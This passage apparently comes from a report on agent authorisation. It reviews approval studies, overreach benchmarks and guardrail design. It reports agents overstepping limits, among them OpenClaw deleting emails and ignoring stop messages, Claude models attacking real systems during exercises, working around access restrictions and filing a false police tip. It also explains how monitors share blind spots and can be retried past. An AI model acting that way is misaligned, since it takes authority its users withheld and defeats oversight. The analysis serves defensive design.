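After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between standing rules and review by a model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The last participants to join all went into the standing-rules group, but the result was similar among those Yan had assigned at random.

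Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, users approved 133 at the time and only 15 ran automatically, because most of the rules were set to "ask". Private data is the clearest example. Every action in that category was overreach, so a "never" rule would have had no downside for the user, but only 10 of the 35 people chose one. Nineteen of the 35 let the agent read private messages, compared with 12 of the 34 who reviewed every action.

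Yan's design can't show why people with standing rules approved more, but the results suggest that sending people fewer requests doesn't by itself make them more careful. The reviewing model sent all seven overreach actions to the user and left out eight harmless ones. People still approved 46.1% of the overreach actions, even though the requests described each action in plain language, with the recipient, amount or data involved.

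Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In every group, most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. The task hadn't included the call, but a traveller might welcome it, and a user who understands such a request and agrees to it has authorised the action. That differs from clicking through a clearly dangerous command, as Anthropic's testers did. People may also be stricter in their own lives, since Yan's simulation put none of their real money or messages at risk.

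People in all three groups reported feeling in control, including those who blocked the least, so a firm can't judge an approval system by asking users whether they feel in control.

### When an agent should ask

An agent can also decide for itself when to stop and ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests this with 156 short scenarios in which a model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most come in matched pairs that are meant to differ in one respect. In one pair, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files. In the first version, the agent is about to move a picture to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, and in the second, it is about to delete the picture permanently.

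Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios, and the majority chose "act" in 69 and "ask" in 71. They often disagreed with each other, so their labels are a rough guide. Agreement with those labels was also a poor test of judgement, because a simple keyword rule gave the same answer as the students in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did, but gave different decisions within only 9 of the 48 matched pairs.

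All ten models asked less often when they had to do the task themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of cases when judging an action described to it, but in only 4.2% when it had tools and was carrying out the same tasks. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways. Still, a firm shouldn't infer how often an agent will ask from how it answers a questionnaire.

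The wording of an agent's question affects whether it acts after getting approval. Pochampally answered the agents' questions with a fixed "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agents then acted in 97.5% of cases when they had asked for simple permission, but in only 33.3% when they had asked about timing, presumably because "yes" doesn't answer "now or on Friday?" An agent should therefore separate requests for permission from requests for information.

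In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied what software practitioners want from permission requests. They interviewed 18 people who use agents, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that people may overstate how carefully they read requests.

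About 77% of the practitioners said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. They also consider whether they could undo the action. Salerno and colleagues suggest that requests include whether the action can be undone and how to recover from it. They warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, because someone who has clicked "allow" 20 times may simply be tired or in a hurry.

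Refusals can be unclear too. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent that was fixing a program. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether it was respecting his refusals or working around them. The researchers recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

### Fewer questions or fixed rules

The main argument for asking users fewer questions is that their attention declines over a session. Users also seem to engage more with larger decisions. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual requests. That comparison is suggestive at best, because people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, and later steps may not match an approved plan.

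A better approval request can also prevent later ones without giving the agent too much authority. *Options, Not Clicks* describes a system in which "Always Allow" applies only within a stated boundary, such as a particular folder, whereas the ordinary version gives the agent unrestricted use of the tool. The 16 participants used the bounded option more than the ordinary one, and each use granted less authority.

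Fixed rules don't depend on anyone's attention, so they work as well on the two-hundredth action as on the first. They also help the agent and its reviewer. When Yang and colleagues gave three agents the missing rules at the start and reran the tasks, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. In Pochampally's tests, three models applied explicit written rules with 97.3% to 100% accuracy, though the cases were simple and had clear answers.

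Getting the rules from users is difficult. Yan's participants mostly postponed the decision, and the four categories were often too broad for a firm answer. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride the user wanted, while "always allow" would have let the agent buy a lounge pass. Yan suggests narrower rules based on the recipient, amount or purpose. Software could propose these rules and the user could confirm them. This is more promising than asking people to write a complete policy, but Yan hasn't tested it.

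On this evidence, fixed rules should cover everything the principal can decide in advance, and the software should ask a person only about the rest. The rules could let the invoice agent pay an approved invoice to the account on file without asking, and bar it from ever deleting a ledger entry. If an invoice lists a new account, the software would hold the payment and show the manager the old and new account numbers, the source of the change and the deadline for cancelling. She could then phone the supplier on a number the firm already has. None of these studies tested whether people stay attentive when such questions come only once or twice a week.

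Her answer also needs a defined scope. If she refuses to pay the new account, the monitor should block all later payments to that account. Otherwise the agent might treat the refusal as an objection to the amount and try again with two smaller payments.

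## How often agents exceed their authority, and how layered guardrails fail

The need for rules and approvals depends partly on how often an agent would exceed its authority without them. A test can measure this only if it leaves the forbidden actions available, because an agent that lacks the delete_record tool can't use it to break a rule against deleting records.

### Overreach when nothing blocks it

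Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, on this principle. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's request, then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent to produce 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria and a list of actions that go beyond the instruction. No access control blocks those actions, but the agent can always finish the task without them. It can also message a simulated user, who refuses any forbidden proposal but never volunteers which actions are forbidden.

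Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that runs a model's tool calls). Across these 24 configurations, 19.2% of the 6,864 runs included overreach. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. GPT-5.6 Sol overreached more often in Anthropic's harness (18.9% of its runs) than in OpenAI's (13.5%).

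Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overreach in one of them. This rate is probably too high for ordinary work, because every task is based on a known failure and contains something that pushes the agent towards repeating it. But the benchmark also misses some overreach, because it counts only the actions listed for each task and stops runs after 35 turns or about five minutes. The comparisons between conditions are more informative than the overall rate.

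More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents overreached in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. In individual combinations of model and harness, the change ranged from a fall of 5.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.6, and no change was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Agents overreached in 19.1% of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, so completing a task doesn't show that an agent stayed within its authority. Some agents overreached and still failed. In one run, the user asked for a sales target stored in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the user's home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps before finishing.

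The researchers also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of the pressure. Agents overreached in 17.6% of runs when the pressure came from malicious text and in 23.5% when it came from an ordinary feature of the work, such as a vague instruction or an approved procedure that took more steps than a shortcut. A filter for prompt injection would not prevent the ordinary cases.

Another 91 pairs differed in whether the forbidden action would cause direct harm, such as losing money or exposing private data. The overreach rate was 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance. A guardrail that checks only for harmful outcomes would miss the 36.6% of all overreach that occurred in tasks without direct harm.

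Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overreached in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area, but it doesn't show that asking prevents overreach. Some boundaries may be easier to recognise, which would make an agent more likely to ask and less likely to cross them. The simulated user also answered every question correctly and never suffered from approval fatigue.

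### Shortcuts that the task didn't need

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where agents exceed their authority without an attacker prompting them. Each of its 648 tasks offers a permitted route that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut that breaks a limit. In one example, an agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact's record. To improve the draft, it also looks up private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox.

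They tested 13 models in 25,207 runs. The table shows six of the models, working without any extra planning software.

| Model | Runs that completed the task | Runs with overreach | Runs that completed the task without overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
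| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed the most tasks also overreached the most. Llama-4-Maverick rarely overreached, mainly because it did so little. AuthorizationBench showed no such link, perhaps because three of its four models completed about 95% of their tasks, which left little variation to compare. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the smallest Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, overreached about as often as the one with 397 billion.

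Most of the overreach was avoidable. For 86.18% of the tasks analysed, at least one run across eight models succeeded without it. But when a person checked 20 of the tasks, the permitted route worked in only 70% of them, so some agents may have overreached because nothing else worked.

Task selection also raised the rates. The researchers kept a task only if two trial models took a forbidden shortcut at least twice in eight combined attempts. One of those models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest rate. Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overreach in ordinary use.

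For every model in the table except Llama-3.3-70B, the most common violation by far was reading data the model didn't need. This tended to happen in the first half of a run, while going beyond the request or continuing after the work was done came later. A limit on reading would therefore matter most at the start of a task, and a check on whether the task is finished towards the end.

Rerunning a task did little to prevent overreach. For the three models with the highest overreach rates, a task that led to overreach in at least one of four attempts did so in about 85% of attempts on average. Software that makes the model plan first and then carry out the plan cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's overreach rate from 61% to 8%, but among its runs without overreach, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

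### What users report

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in ordinary use by collecting 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, three focused on programming and five on AI agents more broadly. Using a language model, they found at least one failure of delegation in 4,367 posts, or 2.7%. These posts described 6,623 separate failures, which they sorted into 23 categories in seven groups.

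Agents misjudged the limits of their authority in 15.7% of the failures, or 14.4% without the 81 complaints that an agent asked for permission too often. In another 13.0%, which the taxonomy puts in a different group, an agent ignored an explicit instruction. The largest group, at 29.0%, covers agents that wasted time or money or stopped too early.

Like the public reports of agents misusing files, these posts don't give a rate per task. They also don't show which failures are most common. Mittal and colleagues described the failures to 73 experienced users, and the categories those users had encountered most often were not the ones that came up most often on Reddit.

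Between 14 and 17 people assessed each category. Five of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control, and only one of 14 had seen an agent expose private information. But participants expected the failures they considered most serious to be the hardest to notice, so some may have experienced these failures without knowing it.

When asked how they would prevent a repeat, participants most often suggested changing the agent's instructions (36% of their longer-term measures), but an instruction is a weak safeguard if the agent can lose it.

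### An instruction lost in a long session

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to her account, which Willison quotes, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent started deleting emails without asking, and it carried on after she sent three messages from her phone telling it to stop. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she had to shut it down from the computer it was running on.

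A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* explains that OpenClaw therefore replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. Yue said that her inbox was large enough to trigger this process, and that the summary left out her instruction.

Her diagnosis may be incomplete. She had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying, "Maybe I missed something". A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her new messages.

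Both of her safeguards depended on the agent. The approval rule was only text in the conversation, and her stop commands were messages that the agent had to read and obey. A reference monitor could have stored the rule where no summary would affect it, and a stop button could have cancelled the agent's access to the mailbox. The small inbox was also a poor test because it never filled the agent's memory. Similarly, testing an invoice agent on ten emails tells a firm little about how it will behave after ten thousand.

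### A limit that rested on a false belief

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions didn't state which systems were part of the exercise, and they said that the model had no internet access, when a configuration error had left it connected. The usual safeguards against cyberattacks were switched off, as is standard in such tests, so the exercises depended on the model being isolated from the internet.

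The four incidents involved seven runs. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the incidents. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. These numbers don't give a rate of overreach, because most of them came from situations where nothing similar could have happened.

Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. It changed its assessment after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. Adding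 clues that the attack was unauthorised made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed.

Anthropic also recreated one of the situations in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave in a real one.

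Agents can overreach in this way even without a configuration error. In a similar exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

The invoice agent could face a similar problem if the firm told it that it was using a practice bank but gave it credentials for the real one. Whether money can move should not depend on the agent's beliefs or instructions. The firm should give a practice agent credentials that work only at the practice bank, and test before each session that the real bank rejects them.

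### A blocked agent that looks for another route

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases. In two of its four categories, Claude worked around restrictions. Some were access token or fee requirements for data, and others were limits in Claude's own tool for fetching web pages. In the other two, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

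One of the forms was a false tip about an unsolved homicide, which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia police in July. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The problem here was a very broad task, whereas in the workarounds a restriction was in place but failed. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations.

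A refusal blocks one action but leaves the agent with the same goal. Suppose the monitor refuses the invoice agent's payment to the timber supplier because the ledger shows that the firm has already paid. If the agent still has delete_record, it can delete the ledger entry and request the payment again, and the check will pass. The PocketOS deletion also began with an agent working around an obstacle.

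It is often useful for an agent to look for another route, such as searching the inbox for an invoice when a supplier's website is down. The monitor's messages should therefore distinguish a fault, which the agent may work around, from a refusal, which it should report to the manager. Since the agent may ignore the message, the monitor should also block attempts to work around a refusal. After refusing a duplicate payment, for example, it could block any change to that supplier's records until a person has looked at the case.

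### Why two checks can miss as much as one

A firm can add a second check to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks miss the same things:

P(both miss) = P(the first misses) × P(the second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, the second misses 10% of what gets past the first, so together they miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same actions, the second catches nothing the first missed, and together they still miss 10%.

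Real checks usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of harmful actions are undetectable by any of the checks, perhaps because the ledger itself contains a false account number. Each check also independently misses some of the other harmful actions, which brings its total miss rate to 10%.

| Number of checks | Harmful actions missed if errors are independent | Missed with a 5% shared blind spot |
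|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

When the checks share this blind spot, a third check adds almost nothing, and adding more of the same kind will never bring the figure below 5%.

In Anthropic's comparison of paid testers with Claude Code's classifier, the testers blocked 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they blocked only 6. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise.

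The security exercises show how an agent's mistake can spread to its monitor. Anthropic tested whether several monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The cyberattack classifiers used with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two.

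Checks are less likely to fail together if they use different evidence. A payment to a thief can pass a policy rule, an outcome check and the finance manager's review if all three take the account number from the same altered ledger. A phone call to the supplier doesn't depend on the ledger. Replacing one language model with another may help less, because the new model would still read the same false number. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, similarly relied on a single faulty sensor.

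Even when checks make independent errors, they offer less protection against an attacker, who can keep trying until an attempt gets past all of them. If two checks together miss 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, an attacker has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

Each added check also blocks some legitimate work. If one check wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate calls, a task with 20 calls has a 64% chance of at least one wrong refusal. With two such checks and independent errors, the chance rises to 87%. A second check that often predicts outcomes wrongly could therefore block a lot of the firm's legitimate work while catching few additional dangerous actions.

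### What happens when a check doesn't answer

A check can also crash, time out or return something unreadable. A system that then lets the action through fails open, and one that blocks it fails closed. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing by default covers actions that no rule mentions. Failing closed applies the same idea to checks that give no usable answer.

Suppose the invoice agent makes 400 payments a month and its monitor is down for 0.5% of them. If the monitor fails open, about two payments a month go out unchecked. This may seem acceptable if the outages are random, but a thief who can overload the monitor, for example by sending thousands of invoices at once, can choose when the unchecked payments happen. If the monitor fails closed, an outage only delays payments, even if a thief causes it.

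The OpenClaw case can be seen as a guard that failed open. The agent had permission to delete emails from the start, and only an instruction stopped it from doing so, so it was free to delete them once the instruction was lost. If the agent had needed Yue's separate approval to delete anything, losing the instruction would have left it unable to delete, and she would have had to repeat her request. Knight Capital's position limit was in effect permanently open, because the firm had never connected it to anything that could block an order.

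Failing closed isn't always safe, since stopping an agent halfway through a ledger correction can cause a second payment. The firm therefore has to choose a safe state for each tool. If the monitor goes down, the agent could keep reading the ledger and finish any correction it had started, but make no new payments. The fallback program could still make scheduled payments.

The same choice arises when the principal loses contact with the agent. The system could check that the manager's stop button is reachable each time before it renews the agent's permission to pay. If her connection failed, the permission would lapse within minutes.

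### Limits that loosen as exceptions accumulate

Limits can also weaken when nothing malfunctions, because people add exceptions to get work done and rarely remove them. Suppose the invoice agent may pay only suppliers on the firm's list, and only for invoices that match an order. In March the manager goes on leave, and the firm lets the agent add new suppliers to the list. This seems safe because every payment still needs an order. In June the firm lets the agent pay bills under $500 without an order, which seems safe because the money can go only to listed suppliers. Together, the two exceptions let a stranger email an invoice for $490 and the agent add the stranger to the list and pay. With a full token bucket of $10,000, the agent could pay 20 such invoices at once.

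Reviewing each exception separately would not reveal this. Twenty exceptions form 190 pairs, and some dangerous combinations involve three or more. Each time the firm adds an exception, it would have to repeat its audit of everything the agent can bring about, with all earlier exceptions included.

Old permissions can also mislead the agent. AuthorizationBench includes pressures such as an expired instruction that still seems to apply and a standing setting that conflicts with the user's current request. If the manager once wrote "pay anything from the landlord" during an office move, the agent may find that sentence in its memory a year later and act on it. A monitor would stop the payment only if the firm had also removed the exception from the monitor's rules.

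People may also become more tolerant of failures after experiencing them. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, participants who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious on a five-point scale, and were more willing to keep delegating, than those who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. They may have learned that the failure is easy to repair. However, the study recruited frequent users, so it would have missed anyone who gave up on agents after a serious loss.

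An end date would help here, as it does with other permissions. If the March exception had ended when the manager returned from leave, the June exception would have been harmless.
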